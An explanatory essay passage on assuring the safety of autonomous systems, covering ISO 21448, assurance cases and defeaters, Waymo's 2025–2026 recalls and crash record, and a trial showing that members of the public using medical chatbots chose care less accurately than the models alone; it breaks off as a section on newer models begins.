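The car industry has a standard for this problem, ISO 21448, published in 2022. It addresses the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns unreasonable risks that arise when nothing has broken but the specification is inadequate, the technology has limits, or people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions.

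ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas. The table uses an invented assistant that steers and brakes a car on motorways.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low sun hides a white lorry from the camera | The car ahead brakes gently on a dry road |
| Unknown | A situation nobody on the project has thought of, in which the car would crash | A situation nobody has thought of, which the car would handle safely |

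Low sun behind a white lorry is a triggering condition, a condition in a scenario that makes the system react hazardously or exposes its inability to cope. It does this because of a weakness in the system, in this case a camera that cannot make out a pale object against a bright sky. The engineers could add radar, or have the car slow down when the sun dazzles the camera. They would then test whether the scenario has moved from "hazardous" to "not hazardous" and check for new hazards, since a car that slows suddenly could be hit from behind.

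ISO 21448 distinguishes two kinds of foreseeable misuse. Direct misuse can trigger a hazard, as when a driver turns on the motorway assistant in a town. Indirect misuse makes a hazard harder to control, as when a driver stops watching the road because the assistant works so well. The standard excludes deliberate abuse that clearly violates the intended use. What counts as foreseeable depends on how much the engineers know about drivers, so a company that never observes its customers may sincerely classify common behaviour as unforeseeable.

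To shrink the unknown hazardous area, engineers have to find new scenarios and then deal with the dangerous ones. They analyse the system's weaknesses, drive in varied traffic, search with simulations, and study accidents and records of ordinary driving. They cannot count the scenarios that nobody has found, but they can estimate how often a new kind will turn up. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is:

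probability that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

Suppose engineers classify 10,000 trips by the most unusual situation in each, and 40 kinds of situation appear only once. The probability that the next trip involves a new kind is then about 40/10,000, or 0.4%. In a fleet that makes a million trips a day, about 4,000 trips on the first day would involve situations missing from the record. The estimate does not show how many of these trips would be hazardous, and most may be harmless. It assumes that the recorded trips resemble actual use and that someone recognises a new kind of situation when it appears.

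### Defining where and how the system will operate

The search is easier if engineers first limit where the system will operate. The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy explains how to set and justify these limits in the first stage of its *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), using the example of a robot that delivers packages in an office.

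The engineers first identify what the robot does autonomously. It can carry packages but cannot load or unload them, so safety partly depends on a person loading it correctly. They then define the domain, which for a car would be its operational design domain. The domain has to include everything the robot might interact with, even things unrelated to its deliveries.

Choosing the right level of detail is difficult. The domain has to specify what the office doors are made of, because some laser sensors cannot detect a translucent door. Similarly, the domain of a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area should list children and adults separately. But if engineers record every difference, they soon have too many combinations to analyse.

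Next, the engineers have to validate the domain and document whether its scope and detail are appropriate. They then define scenarios within it, such as the robot and an employee approaching the same corner from different corridors. Hawkins and colleagues want a range of experienced people to review these scenarios, with simulations to help them picture each one. They also suggest checking the scenarios against data from autonomous systems in operation. The makers of a new robot have no such data, but they could film someone pushing a trolley through the same corridors for a month.

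Finally, the engineers argue that this work is sufficient. They have to show that the domain includes every element that could affect safety and describes each one in enough detail, and that they have identified the relevant scenarios "completely and correctly".

Nobody can literally support the last claim for a city street because, as Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge, the set of scenarios there is too large to specify exhaustively. An earlier paper from the same programme, *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, warns that a complete definition could be intractable in an open environment. A more defensible claim would be that the unidentified scenarios are few and that the system can adapt safely to many of them. Hawkins and colleagues want developers to minimise the number of unidentified scenarios and to design for resilience.

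A smaller domain also helps only if the robot stays inside it, so the guidance requires a separate argument about what happens when the robot leaves.

### Causal models of the environment

*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) analyses why arguments about the safety of autonomous systems remain uncertain, and proposes combining several extensions to conventional assurance. A list of conditions such as rain, darkness and pedestrians does not show how they affect one another. For this kind of assurance, *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) describes the environment in a model that combines fixed constraints, probabilities and causal links, and that a computer can check. The model defines the circumstances in which a system can operate safely,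 and engineers can use it to trace a hazard to its causes and derive requirements.

An invented example shows why causes matter. Rain makes the road wet, which lengthens a car's braking distance. It also makes people open umbrellas, which makes them harder for the car to recognise. Suppose the car misses one pedestrian in 10,000 without an umbrella and one in 1,000 with one. A developer sprays water on a test track, and nobody there carries an umbrella, so the car misses one in 10,000. In real rain, 60% of pedestrians have umbrellas, and the rate is:

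0.6 × 1/1,000 + 0.4 × 1/10,000 = 6.4 in 10,000

The wet track reproduced rain's effect on the road but not its effect on pedestrians, who carry umbrellas. If the developer had drawn a diagram with arrows from rain to umbrellas and from umbrellas to missed pedestrians, a reviewer could have asked which test covered that chain.

Causal models can also help engineers decide what to measure once the car is driving. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) links hazards to measurable conditions such as fog, low light and wet surfaces, and sets a limit for each. The system then uses sensor readings to calculate how much confidence to place in its neural network at that moment.

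The proposals leave considerable uncertainty. Burton and colleagues say only that their extensions together may go some way towards reducing the gaps in assurance. Zou and colleagues also aim to reduce uncertainty rather than remove it. They expect the AI model to retain some weaknesses and want monitoring during operation to counteract them. Their driving examples show that engineers can use the method, but not that it finds more missing assumptions than a careful list would. The method's model will still have no arrow for a factor that nobody thinks of, such as umbrellas.

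### An assumption inside an assurance case

Once engineers have evidence about an assumption, they need to show how the safety argument depends on it. Bloomfield and Rushby summarise their method for this in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024). In each step of the argument, several subclaims should together entail a parent claim, much as E and S entail R in Jackson's formula. A side-claim states any further condition the step needs. A defeater is a reason why some part of the case might be wrong.

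Suppose the manufacturer has redesigned the home heater so that its grille stays cool enough for a sock. Part of the new assurance case could look like this:

- **Parent claim:** The heater does not set fire to cloth in ordinary homes.
- **Subclaim about the machine:** The grille stays too cool to ignite cloth unless something blocks the airflow. Laboratory tests support this.
- **Subclaim about the environment:** Households do not block the airflow with cloth. In a trial, visitors called on sixty households every month for a winter and never found a blocked grille.
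- **Side-claim:** The heater can ignite cloth only through its grille.

The parent claim follows if the two subclaims and the side-claim are true. To judge the trial, Bloomfield and Rushby would first separate what the visitors measured (no blocked grilles during their visits) from what the engineers want to conclude (that households rarely block the grilles at any time).

One measure of how well evidence E supports a claim C is:

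log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

In this formula, E means evidence, not Jackson's environment. Suppose one household in 200 blocks the grille over a winter if the claim is true, and one in ten does if it is false. If every blockage were detected, the probability of finding none in sixty households would be 0.995⁶⁰ ≈ 0.74 if the claim is true and 0.9⁶⁰ ≈ 0.0018 if it is false. Finding none would be about 410 times as likely if the claim were true, which is strong support for it.

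A reviewer then raises the defeater that households tidy up before a visitor arrives. If visitors miss nine out of ten blockages for this reason, the probabilities become 0.9995⁶⁰ ≈ 0.97 and 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55. The ratio falls from 410 to about 1.8 even though the measurements are the same, so the trial supports the claim only weakly.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) names three types of defeater. The reviewer's doubt is an undermining defeater because it challenges the reliability of the evidence. A rebutting defeater would give a reason why the claim is false, such as a photograph of a towel over the grille. An undercutting defeater would challenge the reasoning, for example on the grounds that a curtain could catch fire on the heater's side panel.

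According to *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), the claim a defeater attacks counts as unsupported until someone investigates the defeater, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the assurance case. The engineers investigate by lending out sixty more heaters with temperature loggers inside, and nobody visits. Three of the logs show the pattern of a blocked grille. This confirms the doubt, so the engineers must change the assurance case and possibly the heater.

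They decide to add a sensor that cuts the power when the airflow stops. The subclaim "households do not block the airflow" becomes "the heater cuts its power when something blocks the airflow", which engineers can verify in a laboratory. They keep a record of the defeater so that a later designer does not remove the sensor to save money. If the investigation had shown that the doubt was unfounded, they could have kept it as a comment. They could also have accepted the doubt as a residual risk, but only if they judged that risk insignificant.

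The method has a loophole, because engineers may mark a claim as an assumption, and the software that checks the case then treats it as true. They have to justify the assumption in writing, but the software does not check whether the justification is sound. If they had labelled "households do not block the airflow" as an assumption and written a plausible sentence under it, the case would have looked complete without any home visits. A reviewer should therefore read the list of assumptions first.

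### When an assurance case becomes paperwork

Critics object that a company usually writes its assurance case after deciding to release the product, and then looks for evidence that supports the decision. They add that a long document with many diagrams makes the result look rigorous.

In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the accident found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Preparing the case became largely a paperwork exercise, and they missed the hazards it was meant to find.

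Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby accept that human judgement is fallible and prone to confirmation bias, and regard vigorous, sceptical debate as the best defence. Developers should deliberately look for reasons to doubt their own case, and outside evaluators can add more. Some engineers go further and build the whole argument by trying to eliminate every reason the top claim could be false. In this approach, people get credit for finding problems, which should make them less inclined to defend decisions they have already made.

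But independent review can also become a formality. Haddon-Cave criticised the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case for failing to do its job properly. Review is more likely to work if the reviewers can see the original evidence, start before the launch date is fixed, and have the power to delay the release.

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) warn that poor documentation lets developers game an audit and project false confidence. After reviewing 46 papers, they propose a standard card for each doubt about a safety claim. For example, the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up. Each card records who raised the doubt and why, where it applies, what the developers did about it, and what risk remains. The cards would make it harder to lose an inconvenient doubt between versions of a document,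 but a team could still fill them in mechanically. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two example systems and left user studies for later.

There is little evidence that these methods find the assumptions that matter. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby explain how to record and settle defeaters but leave the systematic search for them to another document. Studies of hazard analysis mostly count the hazards analysts find, because nobody has a complete list to compare them with.

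A company can at least estimate how much its own analysts have missed by having two teams work separately. Suppose one team finds 20 unsupported assumptions, the other finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's assumptions. If it also found half of all the assumptions there are, the total is:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two teams have found 25 different assumptions between them, so about five are still missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method works only if the teams are independent and every assumption is about equally easy to find. In practice, both teams are likely to find the obvious assumptions and miss the obscure ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If nobody on either team had ever taken a hire car on a ferry, neither list would include ferries, and the estimate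 would not reveal the omission.

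## What have driverless cars met on the road that their testing did not settle?

Two teams can compare only the assumptions they put into words. This is harder with driverless cars, because their software learns from examples what a lorry, a cone or a pedestrian looks like, so its makers never state many of their assumptions about the road.

### Data as a specification

Developers label the traffic cones in thousands of pictures and train a model to reproduce the labels, because nobody can write a rule that picks out a cone in every light, from every angle and half hidden behind a van. These examples take the place of a written specification. The National Academies point out that such a specification always has gaps, because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan. Developers have to assume that the model behaves smoothly between the examples, so that if it recognises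 a cone at 20 metres and at 40, it should also recognise one at 30.

Testing often fails to reveal gaps in the training data, because the test data can have the same gaps. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) write in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that developers' assumptions about the system are contained in its architecture and training data, and their assumptions about where people will use it are contained in the test data. Suppose a company films roadworks only by day and in dry weather, and sets aside a fifth of the pictures for testing. The model could find 99.9% of the cones in those test pictures and still miss most cones on a wet night. A reviewer could question the words "by day" in a written specification, but here the reviewer would have to notice that there are no pictures taken at night or in wet weather.

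A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. The National Academies mention a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. A cone detector could learn to rely on workers' orange jackets and would pass every test in which the workers were present.

### How the road comes to differ from the data

The National Academies describe three sources of distribution shift, the difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in service:

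- **Gaps in coverage.** The training data leave out part of the operational design domain, such as snowstorms in which the makers intended the car to drive.
- **Simulated data.** Developers simulate situations that are too rare or dangerous to film, and the simulation differs from reality.
- **A change in the mix.** Situations that were rare in the training data become common in service.

The last of these can cause trouble even if the data include every situation. Training reduces the total number of errors, so it can improve accuracy on common cases while reducing it on rare ones. Suppose 1,000 of a million training pictures show closed lanes. An adjustment that fixes errors on 2,000 ordinary pictures but introduces errors on 500 closed-lane pictures removes 1,500 errors overall, so training will tend to make it. The loss hardly matters where closed lanes are rare, but it does on a motorway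 with roadworks every few miles.

### Can a car detect that it has left its domain?

A car that refused to drive outside its operational design domain would avoid some of these problems, but some of the domain's limits are hard to check from inside the car. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) includes "the requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics" among a domain's limits. A car can check its location by satellite, but to confirm that there is no fog or flood water it has to interpret sensor data, and a learned component will sometimes do this wrongly.

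In a large fleet, even a fairly accurate detector would miss some dangerous trips and raise many false alarms. Suppose the cars make 500,000 trips a week and leave their domain on 500 of them. A detector that catches 95% of these would miss 25 a week. If it also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other trips, it would interrupt about 5,000 safe trips a week, and only about one alarm in 12 would be correct. Its makers could reduce the false alarms by making it less sensitive, but then it would miss more of the dangerous trips.

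A car can also meet something new without leaving its domain. The National Academies call settings where this can happen open worlds, and want systems in them to detect novelty and respond appropriately. But a neural network tends to learn only the features its training task requires. If something new differs from the familiar in a way that never varied in the training data, the network may not detect that it is new. For example, if every police car in the data kept to its lane, a network might classify one that weaves across four lanes as an ordinary police car.

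### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has a large fleet, and its filings with NHTSA describe several situations that its cars handled badly. The filings do not include Waymo's specifications or internal test results. It therefore requires some inference to judge whether a requirement was missing, an assumption about the road was false, or the car performed poorly in conditions its designers had foreseen.

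The table lists five recalls. Waymo owns the cars, so in each case it could change their software or restrict where they drove.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped or slowed for a school bus, then drove on too early | Software update, completed in November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Restrictions on driving where floods were likely, while Waymo developed a final remedy |
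| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Software update and better information about closures |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | Suspension of freeway driving, with no final remedy by 30 November |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Mishandled directions from police at intersections | Software update, completed on 6 November |

### School buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off, and other drivers have to wait. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report. The agency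 thought similar incidents were likely to have happened earlier, given Waymo's mileage and what it had learned from the company.

The car had stopped, so it had presumably detected that it needed to. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's software has features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was waiting, the software could classify it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then drive on to clear the path. These features had been present for some time, but the problem appeared only with a release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour.

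Staying still for a school bus and keeping out of its way are both reasonable aims, but they can conflict. If Waymo had already specified which aim took priority, the August release violated that specification, and repeating an old test on the new software could have revealed this. If not, a requirement was missing, and the old method of prediction had happened to hide the gap. Waymo's remedy stops the software from prioritising a clear path over waiting for the bus, which suggests, but does not prove, that a requirement was missing or wrong. Waymo's cars had already driven over 100 million miles by the end of July 2025, but that driving could not show how an older feature would behave with a new method of prediction.

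Waymo noticed the rise in incidents through its own monitoring and updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. In January 2026 its chief safety officer said that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week, according to Education Week (2026). If "thousands" meant 2,000, in the autumn as well as in January, the cars received about one citation per 1,200 encounters. The true rate of violations was probably higher, because police are unlikely to have cited every one. A company could easily miss a fault this rare in a few hundred test encounters, but a fleet with 2,000 encounters a week would receive one or two citations a week.

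Incidents continued after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The question was the right one, but the design seems to have relied on the assumption that a remote assistant would answer correctly. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

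People drove the other five vehicles that passed the same bus, so human drivers are a low standard here. Waymo's safety board considered how often they commit this offence before deciding on the recall. But a student may still be in front of a stopped car when it moves off. Austin's school district described such a case in a letter quoted by Government Technology, in which a Waymo car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road.

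On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced that it was examining whether the 2025 update had worked. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, in The Straits Times, reports that most of the incidents the agency knew of happened after Waymo finished installing the update. This is partly because the updated software had been on the road for about a year, while the faulty release was there for about two months. Some later incidents may also have had other causes, such as the wrong answer in Austin. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

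### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-an-hour speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reports that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and continued.

The car had detected the danger and its software had a response to it, so the designers must have thought about flooding to some extent. Because the response was unsafe, the most likely explanation is a missing or wrong requirement. The designers could also have judged stopping on a fast road more dangerous than driving slowly through water. In that case, they would have made a false assumption about how deep the water might be.

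Slowing down is often a sensible response to uncertainty. The National Academies recommend it when a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, because the camera may recognise the object from closer up. That reason does not apply to the depth of muddy water, which the car cannot see any better by getting closer.

According to Ullrich and colleagues, a developer whose assumption proves false can either narrow the system's scope until the assumption holds again or change the system so that it works without the assumption. Waymo narrowed the scope the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This relied on a new assumption, that forecasts and maps would identify those roads in time. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California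 DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The earlier restrictions had apparently not been enough. In its reply to the recall, NHTSA required Waymo to submit an amended report describing the final remedy.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo very likely foresaw roadworks, since they are an ordinary part of freeway driving. But on 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane.

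In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the Bay Area incidents happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Failing to recognise roadworks is poor performance in foreseen conditions. Giving the wrong hazard priority is closer to the school bus case, because the specification may not have stated which hazard mattered more.

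The Phoenix cars may also have relied on a false assumption. The construction zones they met had been planned in advance, and Waymo's remedy included better ways to identify such zones before a car arrives. This suggests that Waymo's information about closures was incomplete, though this is not stated directly in the filing.

These 13 incidents happened on only three dates. If one car misreads a row of cones, the next car with the same software is likely to misread it too. Similarly, a hundred correct passes through one construction zone may be little better evidence about a different zone than a single pass.

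Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May, began updating its cars on 16 June and started returning them to freeways on 25 June. The update was meant to help cars recognise construction zones, give those zones more priority over other hazards and slow down when they might be in one. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. These began more than three months after the cars started returning to freeways. If no car entered a closed lane during the summer, the company could easily have concluded that its update had worked.

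On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The department called the cars' repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard" and noted that Waymo had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May. Waymo then suspended freeway service nationwide. To return to California's freeways, it has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

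The department has not said how many tests would be enough, at least in its statements to the press. By the rule of three, if a car encountered 300 construction zones and entered none, we could be 95% confident that it enters fewer than 1% of them. The zones would have to be independent and include the layouts, signs and lighting that the cars will meet. Even then, a fleet that passes 1,000 zones a week could still enter up to ten of them.

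### Directions from police officers

Waymo recalled its cars in November after a collision at an intersection. One of the cars had been following a police officer's directions there when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* does not explain what the software did when it lost sight of the officer. It may have treated the instruction as finished, which would mean the design assumed that an officer's instruction applies only while the car can see the officer.

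Like the school bus incidents, this suggests how a test could miss the danger. The car would pass a test that ended once it had stopped. To reveal the fault, engineers would have to keep the car waiting, block its view for a few seconds, and include other vehicles that make it seem reasonable to move.

California's police also use traffic breaks, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. On 6 November a Waymo car tried to pass one on a San Francisco freeway and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Hogan recalls in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. Traffic breaks are common enough on Californian freeways that Waymo could have foreseen them. Without seeing Waymo's specification, nobody outside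 the company can tell whether the specification lacked a requirement to stay behind the police or the car failed to recognise the manoeuvre.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo tells its critics that its cars crash much less often than human drivers do. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that they were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault.

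| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | Fewer crashes than human drivers would have had |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployment | 82% | 357 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 86 |

Waymo calculated the human rates from police reports and estimates of the distance driven. Because drivers do not report every minor injury, it applied a 32% correction to injury crashes, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. If this means that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, the human rate without the correction would be:

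3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56 per million miles

Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower, so the correction cannot explain most of the difference.

Outside research supports this result for an earlier period. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), and 81% fewer injury crashes, according to Clubic. In Austin alone, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. The study period ended before the August 2025 release that caused the problem with school buses.

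More recent figures come mostly from Waymo, though it has to report crashes to NHTSA. A separate analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the company's crash rate per mile was falling. IIHS president David Harkey nevertheless considers the current data collection system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

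Critics also object that Waymo compares new cars carrying expensive sensors with average traffic, which includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the result mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. This objection is fair against the claim that Waymo's software drives better than an attentive person in a modern car, but weaker against the claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the traffic they replace.

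Empty cars also affect the comparison. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from Californian data that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. A crash cannot injure anyone inside an empty car, so some crashes that would have hurt a human driver do not count as injury crashes for Waymo. But this cannot explain the large reduction in injuries to pedestrians.

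The serious-injury figure is less certain because it is based on few crashes. A 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes, implies about 58 crashes for human drivers and three for Waymo. Two more serious Waymo crashes would lower the reduction to about 91%, which would still be impressive.

Deaths are rarer still, and Clubic reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately. Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show that driverless cars cause no more deaths than human drivers, but their figure assumes that nobody dies. Federal data include at least one fatal crash, in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was killed by another car, whose driver fled. Counting this death regardless of fault would raise the required distance to about 435 million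 miles.

### How can a low crash rate hide an unsafe response?

A car can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still respond dangerously in one kind of situation, because an average gives little weight to rare situations. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 passes a closed lane and that Waymo's cars have 67 injury crashes per million miles there, which is 100 times their usual rate. Their average rate would be:

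0.9999 × 0.67 + 0.0001 × 67 ≈ 0.68 per million miles

This rate is still 82% below the human rate, even though the cars would be about 18 times as dangerous near closed lanes as an average human driver is on an average road. In 271.3 million miles, they would probably have about two injury crashes near closed lanes, with a 16% chance of having none.

Crash statistics also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. A Tucson news site's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that federal data showed no incidents involving Waymo cars and freeway construction in Phoenix. Yet Waymo's recall filing lists six cars that drove into construction zones there in April. Both can be correct, because the federal data cover crashes and a car can enter a construction zone without hitting anything.

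Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the 11 incidents with closed lanes in October and November, and that no car hit anything. Even if they were independent, 11 incidents without a collision would be compatible with a collision in nearly one in four:

(1 − p)¹¹ = 0.05

p ≈ 0.24

Waymo's comparison with human drivers may not cover freeways. An older copy of its safety page describes the human benchmark as covering surface streets, meaning ordinary roads rather than freeways. A good record on surface streets provides little evidence about freeway construction zones, where traffic is faster and workers are on foot a few feet from it.

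The average still matters for deciding whether driverless cars should replace human drivers. At the rates Waymo reports, replacing all its cars with human drivers over the same distance would lead to about three more injury crashes per million miles. Waymo would not have to stop all its cars to fix how they respond to school buses or roadworks, because it can restrict them in those situations and leave them running elsewhere. California did much the same in November, when it barred Waymo from freeways but let its cars keep carrying passengers on surface streets.

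## Does medical AI that passes its tests work with real patients and clinics?

Unlike a driverless car, which acts directly on what it senses, a medical AI model usually relies on a person to decide what to tell it and what to do with its answer. Developers therefore have to make assumptions about that person, and they don't test those assumptions if they only give the model a complete description of a case and mark its answer.

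### A trial with members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026; preprint 2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much the user affects an LLM's performance as a medical assistant. Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,298 UK adults and asked them to imagine being ill at home. Each participant read up to two of ten written scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke.

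Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers counted a participant's answer as correct if it included at least one condition from that list.

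The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

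The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that a little under half of the control group's answers were correct. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care, and all the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

### Where the right answer was lost

The conversations show that information went missing in both directions.

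| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model names a relevant condition when it reads the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model mentions a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant names a relevant condition afterwards | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

The first drop, of about 26 percentage points on average, happened because the model did not get the necessary facts or did not use them properly. The second, of at least 34 points, happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants named, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

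The scoring may exaggerate the gap, because a longer list has more chances of including a correct condition. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, although they were asked for all the relevant ones. But the scoring can't explain why chatbot users did worse than the control group, who answered the same question.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out some necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. The models also made mistakes. One recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

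In the most extreme case, two people described the same haemorrhage in very similar messages. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers treat this as inconsistency by the model. But according to the statistics blog StatsChat (2026), the first person had emphasised that the headache came on suddenly, while the second had not mentioned how it started. A sudden start is one sign that distinguishes this kind of stroke from a migraine. A patient with no medical training has no reason to know that this matters, but a doctor would have asked about it.

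In Jackson's formula, the specification was to name conditions from a full description, and the models came close to meeting it. The requirement was that a person at home chooses the right care. To conclude that a model that meets the specification will also satisfy the requirement, a developer has to assume that people report the symptoms that matter and can pick out the best suggestion in the reply, but both assumptions were often false.

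### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers commonly test medical models on questions from doctors' licensing exams. Bean's team selected 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered the scenario correctly. Exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did, so a developer could not have used them to predict which scenarios people would do badly on.

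Simulated patients are a more realistic test. The researchers repeated the trial with GPT-4o replacing the participants and told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did. How often they named a relevant condition in a given scenario was unrelated to how often real people did.

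The simulated patients were also too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did.

The trial was also partly a simulation, because the participants were not ill. They had a clear written account of their symptoms, which real patients don't have, but less reason to try hard than someone in pain. Bean's team recommend that systems that succeed in such scenarios go on to increasingly realistic tests.

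### Have newer models solved the problem?

The models in Bean's trial date from 2024, and newer ones score higher on medical benchmarks. Two studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about whether the newer models give safe advice on how urgently someone needs care.

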